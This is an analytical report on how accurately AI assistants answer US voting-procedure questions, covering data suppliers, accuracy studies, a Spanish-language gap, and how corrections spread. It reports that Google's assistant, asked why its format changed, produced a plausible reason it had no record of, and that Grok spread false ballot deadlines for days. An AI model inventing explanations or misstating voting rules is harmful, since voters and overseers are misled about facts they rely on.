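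Several assistants also depend on the same organisation, Democracy Works. This isn't new. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reported in 2024 that Google and TikTok had both chosen it. But the dependence matters more when the data appears in the answer itself instead of behind a link. If Democracy Works misread a state's deadline, several assistants could give the same wrong date, and a careful voter who asked both ChatGPT and Gemini would take their agreement as confirmation. Developers could make a similar mistake with polling places by checking Democracy Works' data against Google's Civic Information API, which contains the same data.

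Still, there is a good case for having one supplier. Local election offices can't each maintain a connection to every AI company, and Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) argues that the organisation saves them from having to. One correction can also fix every assistant that queries the feed live. Using one supplier is probably better than leaving each assistant to search on its own, provided that someone outside Democracy Works regularly checks its records against the official sources. Funding is a further risk, because Democracy Works relies partly on donations and a bad year for fundraising could affect products that millions of people use.

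Finally, these safeguards are part of particular products. OpenAI announced its voting data for ChatGPT, and Anthropic described its banner as a feature of Claude.ai. Other companies use the same models through a programming interface to build chatbots for banks, universities or newspapers. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that models accessed this way don't necessarily come with the consumer apps' instructions, filters and election safeguards. A student who asks a university's chatbot how to vote on campus may therefore be using the same model as a ChatGPT user, but without a voting data feed unless the university or its contractor has added one.

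## How accurate are assistants on voting procedure, and where do their errors come from?

Assistants answer questions about voting procedure far better than they did in early 2024, but they still get a noticeable share wrong. In the most detailed test of 2026, about one in eight English answers was outdated or inaccurate, and about one in six left out something the voter needed. Other published failure rates range from zero to 90%, mainly because researchers asked different questions and defined failure differently.

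### From half wrong to almost no errors

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news site Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, gathered more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists to grade five AI models. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that small teams put 26 questions to each model and, by majority vote, judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. The share was lowest for GPT-4, at 19%, nearly half for Claude 2, and more than 60% for each of Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

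Some of these mistakes could have kept people from voting. All five models gave wrong answers about how to register in Nevada. Four put the cutoff weeks before the election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. The teams also asked where to vote in seven zip codes. Gemini got six of them wrong, often by listing addresses that weren't polling places there. GPT-4 did much better because it linked to official websites instead of listing addresses.

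The researchers queried the models through developer programming interfaces, and the models seem to have answered only from what they learned in training. Meta called the results "meaningless" because the public uses Meta AI, not Llama 2. That objection has some merit. For example, none of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org, where OpenAI had just promised to send voters, but the referral may have existed only in ChatGPT. The graders could also see which model had written each answer, and some questions were about fraud claims or vote counting instead of procedure. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the 51% is mainly useful as a starting point.

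By the autumn of 2025, errors on simple questions were much rarer. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews how to register in six states and when those states would hold their primary and general elections. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it asked about more topics, such as voting by mail and polling places, in three of those states and found no errors.

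Part of Google's improvement may have come from writing less. On or around February 2, midway through the second round, Google stopped showing written summaries for many election questions and showed only a list of links, which can't contain a wrong deadline. The text shrank from an average of about 225 words to nine. ChatGPT's clean record is better evidence of progress, although it covers fairly simple questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

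CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* cites Google's switch as a prime example of how often AI companies change their products. These changes also make results like these go out of date quickly. States United tested the free products available at the time and didn't name the models behind them, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since.

Referrals were less frequent in the second round. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% when the question was where to find the nearest polling place, but about a third for all other questions. Google's written summaries mentioned a state site in 55.6% of cases.

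Google's score fell to zero after the switch to links because States United was looking for a recommendation in the text, and there was no longer any text. The score makes the change look worse than it was. The lists from sessions without a Google account still had an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. A voter could usually get to the right place, but had to pick it out from nearly ten links without help.

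States United also asked Google AI why its format had changed. The reply cited accuracy and publishers' concerns, and added that the change would make AI search easier to monetise. This reply isn't evidence of company policy, although States United's conclusions treat it as Google's explanation. A language model normally has no record of why its developer made a product decision, and it can produce a plausible reason from what people have written about the company. Google's long-standing caution about elections is at least as likely to explain the change.

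### Six models in ten states

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models harder questions about voting, with web search enabled. They wrote 15 questions for each of ten states after consulting current and former election officials. Seven were nearly the same in every state, and eight dealt with local rules or recent changes. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 1,800 answers.

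Before grading, the researchers established the correct answers as of a stated date, using official websites supplemented by news of court cases and new laws. A complete answer had to include the relevant deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model then flagged possible problems in each answer, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

The analysts gave an answer the top grade if it was current, accurate and complete for the question. They marked it incomplete if its core was right but a voter following it could still miss a deadline or lose their vote. They marked it outdated if it presented old dates or rules as current, and inaccurate if it contradicted the ground truth in some other way, for example by listing a document requirement that doesn't exist.

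In English, 71% of answers got the top grade and 16% were incomplete. The remaining 12% were outdated or inaccurate, in roughly equal parts. Performance varied widely between models, as the shares of accurate and complete answers show:

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
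| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet are estimates based on the reported drop in each model's score. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since June, so the ranking may no longer hold.

An average can hide differences between models. According to the summary line of Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026), an article in TIME, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude gave incomplete or outdated answers "nearly a third" of the time, but that figure is the average for all six models. The average was about a fifth for the three named companies and about one in nine for OpenAI's model.

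The results probably make assistants look somewhat worse than they are for a typical voter. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of controversy. Except for Meta's, they also tested every model outside its consumer app, which may have extra safeguards. They ran each question only once per language, so small differences between models mean little.

Incomplete answers matter too, though they are harder to judge than wrong ones. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mailed ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, assistants explained the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained the signature check. Voters were therefore unlikely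 to learn of the exception unless they already knew to ask about the rule.

Citations were a poor guide to accuracy. The models mostly cited respectable sources, with government sites making up 60% of all citations and civic nonprofits about 25%. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, relied on government sites to very different degrees, and GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations while Gemini gave 2,648. Meta's Muse Spark cited Instagram more than any other non-government source, but its answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as its other answers.

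Whether a model cited anything mattered much more. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the model hadn't searched the web for the answers without citations.

The data don't support De la Fuente and colleagues' conclusion that voters without a paid subscription are more likely to get poor guidance, because the study tested the versions that each company offers free of charge. The more expensive models tended to give more complete answers (GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per answer, ten times as much as DeepSeek's model), but this shows only that some companies' free models are better than others'.

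### The gap in Spanish

Every model did worse in Spanish. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points less than in English, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. About two thirds of the gap came from omissions. Spanish answers more often gave the right basic rule but left out the deadline, exception or list of documents needed to act on it.

The gap between English and Spanish was especially wide on one of the simplest questions, whether people could vote by mail in a given state. In English, 77% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% in Spanish. Minnesota had the widest gap of any state, with 77% in English and 50% in Spanish. The Spanish answers weren't shorter, but they left out more of the important information.

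The gap may exist partly because models look things up less often in Spanish. In a separate set of questions about false or misleading claims, one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources, compared with about 3% in English. If the same was true of questions about procedure, more of the Spanish answers would have relied on memory. De la Fuente and colleagues think the gap is unlikely to close just because models improve, since the models often have the missing information but leave it out.

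Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that assistants also failed more often on questions in Spanish. The study covered seven assistants and included Spanish questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In those states, 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so a voter who followed a link would usually have landed on a page in English.

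Neither study tested languages such as Arabic or Haitian Creole, but De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar problems there. That guess seems reasonable, since models have generally been trained on less text in those languages than in Spanish.

### Why some published figures look much worse

Forum AI has experts grade chatbots' answers. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and their answers about elections failed 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg doesn't give the model versions, and the companies have updated several of the products since May.

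That 90% includes every answer that fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so an answer with every fact right could still fail because of its sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error. This figure is more relevant, but it is still about three times the share of outdated or inaccurate answers that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English.

The subject matter probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, describes the study as an assessment of chatbots on news and current events. An answer about the state of a Senate race may contain a dozen claims about polls, people and money, some of them only days old, and a single mistake counts against the whole answer, whereas the registration deadline in Georgia is one fact that the state has already published. Forum AI's results are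 a good reason to be careful with chatbots as a source of political news, but they are weak evidence about how well an assistant can explain voting procedure.

Anchor Change also writes that chatbots fail at fact-checking "nearly every time", which treats the combined 90% as if it were a rate of factual error.

A subheading in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), published just before the election, gives a "nearly 48-percent error rate". The number comes from a Washington Post investigation, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), which had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides to the races and candidates for addresses in every American county. Of these guides, 48% didn't say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one.

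Those two figures imply that about 11% of all the guides gave a wrong district. That is less than a quarter of 48%, but it is still serious because these voters were reading about candidates they couldn't vote for. A missing district is a much smaller problem than a wrong one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors because they usually didn't name a district, while Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. If an assistant can't match an address to a district map, it is better to leave out the district and preferably link to the state's lookup tool.

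The Post also tested knowledge of what was on the ballot, not of voting procedure. The guides in its test contained serious errors, including a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, but a question about when the polls close is easier to answer.

### Bad sources or weak models?

Most of the models in the June test could search the same web, so comparing their answers helps explain their mistakes. If nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer, the right one was probably hard to find. If some got it right, the information was available, and the weaker models missed or misread it. De la Fuente and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the low scores in Arizona and Ohio.

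In 2026, Arizona voters whose signature on a mailed ballot didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, so the deadline was Sunday, November 8, but under the old rule it would have been Tuesday, November 10. A voter who relied on the old limit and called the county on Monday would have been too late.

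Most of the tested models made this error, which suggests a fault in the available sources. The legislature had changed the limit only for elections from 2024 to 2026, so the older wording was probably much easier to find than the exception. The overall scores are consistent with this explanation, since no model got more than 70% of its Arizona answers fully right and none got less than about 47%.

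Still, the right deadline must have been possible to find, since Gemini avoided the mistake. Of the 12 answers to this question, 7 contained outdated or inaccurate information, so at least three of the other five models avoided the mistake in one of the two languages. The sources made the error likely, but a more careful search could apparently prevent it.

Models made a similar error in Minnesota, often telling absentee voters that their witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult U.S. citizen has qualified since 2024. In Pennsylvania, each of the six models missed a 2025 court ruling on misdated ballot envelopes in at least one language. In all three states, a rule change had made many older pages inaccurate, much as happened to Ohio's 2025 calendar when the state changed its ballot deadline.

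Each model answered 30 questions about Ohio, counting both languages. The best model got about 25 fully right (83%) and the worst got 9 (30%). The range was wider in North Carolina, from 87% to 27%. The best scores show that good answers were available online, so most of the difference must come from the models, including how well they handle Spanish.

But the models shared errors on Ohio too. A voter who hadn't updated their address before the deadline asked whether they could still vote. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate, the same number as for Arizona's signature deadline. The models tended to oversimplify a complicated rule. Some sent the voter to the wrong polling place, and some exaggerated what happens to a provisional ballot (one that officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility) cast at the wrong location.

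This weakens the rule of thumb a little. If models all tend to turn a rule with several conditions into one confident instruction, they will make the same mistake even when their source is accurate. To find out whether the source or the models caused an error, someone has to check whether the pages the models cited contained the right answer.

The Post's reporters did this for some of the errors they found and identified a third cause, unofficial websites. ChatGPT had placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which contained the same error and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the page. The error arose because the search picked an amateur's site over an official one, not because an election office had published anything wrong.

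Assistants also seem to do better on subjects that have been written about more. The six models that struggled with Minnesota's witness rule rejected false or misleading claims about elections in 91% of their English answers. In the 2024 test, the only question that all five models answered to every grader's satisfaction was about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Angwin and colleagues suspected that the companies had added special safeguards for that claim. Another likely reason is that journalists and officials have rebutted the famous claims thousands of times, while very few people have written about who may witness an absentee ballot.

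The cause of an error determines who can fix it. An election office may improve the answers of every assistant that searches the web by taking down an old page or adding a clear notice about a temporary law. Only the provider can fix a model that leaves out an exception stated on the new page, or a model that doesn't search at all.

### October 2026 and after

Gardner reports the most recent test of answers about voting procedure, which her organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned. The test used common questions from Google's autocomplete and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

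The 13.9% is close to the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in June, even though the two teams used different questions, products and places. A rate of about one answer in eight is therefore more credible than if only one study had found it. Gardner's second figure shows that fewer than half of the errors were likely to keep someone from voting.

The products again differed widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A date that is too late is more dangerous than one that is too early, which only makes the voter hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic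 disputed parts of the findings.

It is too early to tell from these numbers whether the new election data feeds work. ChatGPT and Claude started getting Democracy Works data in October, so a sample from that month could include answers from before and after each change. Schaul and Duncan write that the two companies' partnerships didn't prevent significant errors in the Post's voter guides, but those guides covered candidates and districts, while the feeds mainly supply dates, rules and voting locations.

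As of early December, no published test seems to have compared answers with and without the feeds. Gardner planned a final report with data through Election Day, which could show whether ChatGPT and Claude improved at the end of October. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published two weeks after the vote, still lists the technology's reliability as an open question.

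Based on the June errors, a feed should help most with problems like Arizona's signature deadline, provided its maintainers have noticed the temporary law. It would probably do less for the Ohio voter who had moved, because the right answer depends on where they moved from and when, which the assistant would have to ask.

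## How do corrections of false voting information spread?

When a provider fixes a wrong answer about a voting date, voters who ask later get the right date, but those who already have the wrong one need a correction that they see and believe in time to act on it. On social media, the hardest part is reaching people, because most corrections arrive late or never appear. People who see one usually believe it. Researchers know much less about whether corrections change what voters do, and nearly all of their work concerns public posts rather than an assistant's private answers.

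### Late notes and missing fact-checks

The best-documented correction system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which runs a similar system, publishes 6%.

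Under X's scoring rule, a good note can fall short of the required score because too few people have rated it. X's software estimates how much more helpful each rater finds a note than their usual generosity and viewpoint would predict. If the average of these estimates is r and the number of ratings is k, the note's score is roughly r × k/(k + 9), and it has to reach 0.40. A note with nine ratings therefore needs an average of 0.80, while one with 90 ratings needs only 0.44.

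This prevents a few allies from getting a note published, but it also holds back notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main scoring model's other conditions. A third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in that group, 44% got no ratings after the first day. A note about drop box hours in one county would probably have the same problem, since few raters would know or care about them.

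Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added nearly 36,000 notes, but notes that X's current rule also publishes would have appeared only about an hour sooner. Much of the delay comes earlier, before anyone has written a note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since July 2025, which could shorten the wait for a first note.

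Community Notes on X usually appear after most of a post's audience has seen it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) reviews a study in which notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. It also cites a campaign group's finding that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 U.S. election. Notes on controversial subjects do worse because raters from opposing sides seldom agree on them.

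*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note cuts reposts by 46.1% after it appears, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life. It cuts views by 13.5% after it appears and by 5.5% overall. This helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts.

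Ordinary users correct misleading posts on X much faster than Community Notes do. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), more than 99% of the misleading posts that eventually got a note had already received a correcting reply. But readers have to open the replies to see these corrections, then decide which ones to believe.

Professional fact-checkers are slower still, and they often skip the rumours closest to voting procedure. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 midterms. Fact-checkers addressed 47% of them, and the median fact-check came four days after the rumour. They covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to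 voting. Wack and colleagues counted only articles that called themselves fact-checks, which excludes notices on county websites, so officials may have corrected more of these rumours than the figures suggest.

People's reading habits also limit who sees a correction. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues analysed the web browsing of about 1,600 Americans around the 2020 election. Biden supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles that challenged claims of election fraud, while Trump supporters, who were more likely to believe those claims, saw 3.5. The data exclude social media. People have less reason to avoid news about where to vote, but a correction about one county's polling places gets far less coverage than a national dispute over fraud.

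### Do people believe corrections from officials?

Lavigne and colleagues also tested whether corrections work on people who do read them. In January 2021 they showed half of 3,847 adults a shortened Associated Press fact-check about election fraud. Belief in the false claims was 0.20 points lower in that half than in the other, on a four-point scale. The article helped both Trump's supporters and his opponents tell true claims from false ones, so refusal to accept corrections doesn't seem to explain why these beliefs last.

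*Electoral officials can do little to combat information which undermines elections* (Calfano, Harknett and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 8,809 adults. Some saw stories claiming that people could submit absentee ballots for the dead, and some also saw a rebuttal from a secretary of state. The rebuttals did not measurably reduce concern about election security and fraud.

The results don't support Calfano and colleagues' further claim that the officials' messages to some extent made matters worse. That claim rests on a comparison with people who had read only entertainment and other non-political stories. The groups with significantly more concern had read both the false claim and stories about leaked emails from the secretary of state. Among the groups that read both, concern was highest without a rebuttal, though the differences were too small to be reliable. The experiment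 also measured general worry about fraud, which is harder to change than belief in one claim.

It may matter who gives the correction. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested messages from people who vouched for an election even though their side might gain from doubting it. They compared these with prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim in advance and explaining why it is wrong. Both worked in the United States and Brazil, but the effects of prebunking lasted longer. Scientific American (2025) reports that false beliefs fell from 19.5% to 12.3%. The government has since deleted its page about election rumours, which the researchers had used.

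### AI-written warnings

AI can also write warnings about election rumors. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,432 registered voters, run between October 24 and November 4, 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the warnings, each about either votes by non-citizens or errors in voter rolls. About nine in ten participants discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read an article. A control group got AI-written material on making a plan to vote and on voting rights after a felony conviction, in the same two formats.

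Everyone then read two real articles that made false or unsupported claims about their assigned subject, and rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10. The warnings lowered agreement by 0.32 points compared with the control group. When 4,385 of the participants answered again one to three weeks after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. Both effects are small compared with the gap between the parties before the experiment, when Republicans' average agreement was about 4.5 points higher than Democrats'.

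The warnings also lowered agreement with rumours on the subject participants had not discussed, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. These effects were larger than the effect on the rumours the warnings addressed, perhaps because participants had not just read articles promoting the undiscussed rumours. Confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points, close to the 0.19 in an earlier article-only experiment, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024). After the election, Linegar and colleagues could no longer distinguish this gain from zero.

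The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. Only 624 people were assigned to an article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, it gives an election office little reason to build a chatbot when a clear page might work as well.

None of these experiments tested corrections of a wrong deadline or polling place. People should accept these corrections more easily, because few have a political stake in whether a ballot is due on Monday or Tuesday. But the corrections are harder to prepare, because nobody knows in advance which county's deadline an assistant will get wrong. Fraud rumours return at every election, so officials can write warnings about them months ahead.

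### Does a correction change what people do?

Researchers have mostly measured online behaviour. In tests that Mohammadi and colleagues review, users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or share it. The experiments by Lavigne, Calfano, Linegar and their colleagues measured opinions but did not record whether participants voted.

The closest evidence on voting comes from official messages that weren't corrections, such as Pennsylvania's postcards to unregistered residents, which raised registration and turnout by about one percentage point. A correction might do more for each person it reaches, since someone who asked when to return a ballot already intends to vote. But it has to arrive in time. In Ohio, a correction that arrived 26 hours after a voter had mailed a ballot too late might leave the voter with no good way to make the ballot count.

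### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, officials in New Hampshire had less than two days to correct a false message. On the evening of Sunday, January 21, voters began receiving calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip Tuesday's primary and save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a local Democratic figure who had nothing to do with the calls. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) reports more than 9,500 calls.

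On Monday, the day before the primary, New Hampshire's attorney general told voters to disregard the robocall message and explained that voting in the primary would not stop them from voting in November. The office's notice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), also asked recipients to report when they got the call and what it said.

Finding those responsible took longer. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) reports that by February 6 investigators had used call records to trace the calls to a Texas company. The Federal Communications Commission (2024) later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that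 a federal court ordered Kramer late in 2025 to pay three voters $22,500, and that he refused.

David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, told ABC News in 2026 that the state had "reacted very quickly", and the dates support this. But they don't show how well the response worked, and the attorney general's announcements include no figures for how many recipients heard the correction before the polls closed or how many stayed home. Officials did have some advantages. Everyone had received much the same message, so one statement could answer it, and news organisations had an obvious reason to cover an impersonation of the president.

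### Grok's ballot deadlines

Correcting xAI's assistant Grok took much longer. President Biden withdrew from the election on July 21, 2024. Within hours, Grok was falsely stating that "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election" and naming nine, including Minnesota, Michigan and Ohio. The deadlines were for changing the list of candidates, not for voting, and all nine states still allowed changes.

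Only paying X subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. But people copied the wrong answer into public posts that reached millions, according to a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Grok kept giving it until July 31.

On August 5, five secretaries of state sent that letter to Elon Musk, X's owner. They asked X to direct Grok users with election questions to CanIVote.org, as OpenAI was doing with ChatGPT. On August 21, X told Minnesota's office that it had changed Grok. The chatbot now began its answers to such questions with a line recommending Vote.gov instead, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* (2024).

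The false answer lasted ten days, and the referral came 31 days after the error first appeared and 16 days after the five secretaries' letter. The office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, in its news release about the change, criticised X for delaying the correction even after learning of the mistake. The letter had asked X to change its future answers, but not to contact people who had already seen the false one.

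### Why an assistant's error is harder to correct

Officials learned of Grok's mistake because users had made it public. An assistant's answer usually appears on only one person's screen, so nobody else can notice that it is wrong, reply to it or rate a note on it. Election officials have sometimes had channels for reporting false posts to social media companies, but a private answer has no public link to include in a report.

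A model's answer may also vary between users. In the June 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues, some models gave the right rule in one language and the wrong one in the other. An official who hears about an error and asks the same question might get a correct answer and conclude that the voter misunderstood. Officials also have difficulty writing a public statement, because they don't know how many people got a wrong date or whether they all got the same one.

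Assistants can also spread corrections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the center's tests of the major chatbots. The chatbots disputed every election conspiracy theory researchers put to them, even under repeated questioning. But one response in three contained a factual error, so a chatbot could correctly dispute a claim about mail ballot fraud and still give a voter wrong details about mail ballots.

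### The path of a correction through an AI product

Suppose an Ohio county discovers that its website still has the calendar with the old ballot deadline. If the county posts a new calendar but leaves the old file online at its own address, a search can still find the old file. The county has to remove it or clearly mark it as out of date. But removing it can break links. Norden found that many of the broken links in chatbots' answers led to federal pages that the government had taken down. Redirecting the old address to the new calendar avoids both problems.

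Next, the search engine has to revisit the page and update its index, the stored record of the pages it has visited. It may not revisit a small county's site for some time, and until it does, an assistant that searches the web may receive the old text. An assistant that uses an election data feed depends instead on the aggregator's staff, who have to learn of the change, check it and update the record.

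Even then, the assistant may not use the new information at once. If the provider caches replies from the feed, the assistant will repeat the old deadline until the stored copy expires. If a question doesn't trigger a search, the model can still give the old deadline months later from what it learned in training. Correcting the information in one of these places doesn't correct it in the others, so a provider should check the final answer as well as the data behind it.

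The old answer also stays in the user's chat history. A voter who reopens the conversation to check the date will see the same mistake. If they ask a follow-up question, the model's input includes its earlier answer, and it may repeat the wrong date without searching again.

Most of the models in the June test put Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature two days after the actual date, Sunday, November 8. If a provider had corrected its assistant on the Friday before the deadline, anyone who asked on Saturday would have had the right date, but someone who had asked on Thursday would have had no reason to ask again and could have missed the deadline.

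### Could providers tell the people they misinformed?

A provider can often message users who have accounts and may still have their conversations on file, but identifying which users received wrong answers is harder. A search for "ballot deadline" would return correct answers along with wrong ones, so software would have to read each conversation, work out the voter's state and circumstances, and compare the answer with the rule in force that day. It would miss people who had deleted their chats or used the assistant without an account. It would also miss many who used another company's chatbot built on the same model, since the model's developer may not know who they are.

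Keeping conversations about voting longer so that the company can correct them later creates a considerable privacy risk, because it gives hackers more to steal and governments more to demand. Questions about voting can reveal where someone lives, whether they are a citizen, whether they have a criminal conviction and whether they plan to vote. Some users would be alarmed to learn that a company had searched their chats for such questions, even if it did so to help them.

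A provider could reduce this privacy risk by storing less. When an answer comes from a data feed, the software could save only which account asked and which record it used, then delete that information after the election. If the aggregator corrected the record, the provider could notify those accounts without reading any conversations. The saved information would still show that the user had asked about voting in a particular state, so it would be better to let users choose, perhaps with a button to be notified if the date changes. This method would catch errors in the record, but not errors a model made by misreading a correct record or answering from memory.

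For a widespread error, a notice to every user in the affected state would be simpler. Meta already lets election officials send Voting Alerts to people in their area on Facebook, and an assistant could show a similar banner using only a rough location. Most people who saw it would not have received the wrong answer, so the banner should give the right deadline without repeating the false one. It would also reach people without accounts if they opened the assistant again in time, which in the Arizona example means by Sunday.

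## What did earlier cooperation between election officials and platforms achieve?

Before voters put questions to AI assistants, election officials worked with search engines and social networks in two ways. They have supplied voting information for the companies to display since 2008, and they also reported false posts. The main federal channel for reporting posts closed in 2022, and a dispute over whether it amounted to censorship went to the Supreme Court. There is little independent evidence that either practice left voters better informed.

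### Official facts on other companies' pages

The longest-running example is the Voting Information Project, which still collects the polling places that Google shows. In 2008 many voters were looking online for where to vote, but no source listed polling places from every state in one format. The Voting Information Project's testimony that September (2008) describes a partnership between election officials, a programme of the Pew Charitable Trusts and the JEHT Foundation, with technical help from Google.

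According to the Voting Information Project, states collect and package their data, and the project's staff convert it to a standard format, check it and publish it. *Voting Information Project (VIP)*, a profile by the mapping software company Azavea, reports that the project grew from nine states to 20 by the 2010 elections. Officials had a practical reason to take part, since Pew had found that putting voting information online saved governments money by reducing phone calls and visits from voters.

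The project later added early voting sites and ballot drop-off points and began to cover smaller elections, according to the Voting Information Project's *Our History*. *What's Next for the Voting Information Project?* (Watson-Strong and Schuler, 2016) called it "one of the most successful civic tech projects in history", but one of the writers worked for Google and the other for Pew, so the founders were judging their own project. Its funding was less secure. The same post announced that Pew would begin leaving the elections field in 2017. Democracy Works took over in June 2018 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Voting Information Project Gets New Home*, 2018) and still runs the project (Democracy Works, *Voting Information Project*).

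Google's *Recapping our work on the 2022 U.S. midterm elections* (2022) reports that people saw its voting features more than 140 million times that year. The features used data that Democracy Works and similar groups had obtained from state and county offices. Google calls them one of the most effective ways to connect people to reliable election information, but it doesn't compare them with anything. The view count includes repeat views and views by voters who already knew the answer, so it doesn't measure how many people learned something from the features.

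Facebook's Voting Information Center, which opened in August 2020, put registration and voting information on one page in Facebook and Instagram. Wagner (2020) reported in *Facebook adds voting hub to combat election disinformation* that the information came from state officials and groups such as the Bipartisan Policy Center, and that the company expected to reach 160 million Americans. By late September, 39 million people had visited the page, according to Facebook (2020).

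Facebook also set a target that was closer to a real effect. It aimed to help 4 million people register to vote (Gleit, 2020, *Launching Our US 2020 Voting Information Center*). The company later extrapolated from a few states that had shared data and estimated that it had helped 4.5 million. *Civic Engagement and Internet Platforms* (2021), an outside review of what the platforms did in 2020, treats that figure as Facebook's claim, not as an established result.

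That caution is right, because many of those people would have registered anyway in a presidential year. Pennsylvania's 2016 postcards are better evidence, since the state sent none to a random group for comparison. Facebook could have made a similar comparison without denying anyone the information, for example by showing the notice a week earlier in randomly chosen counties.

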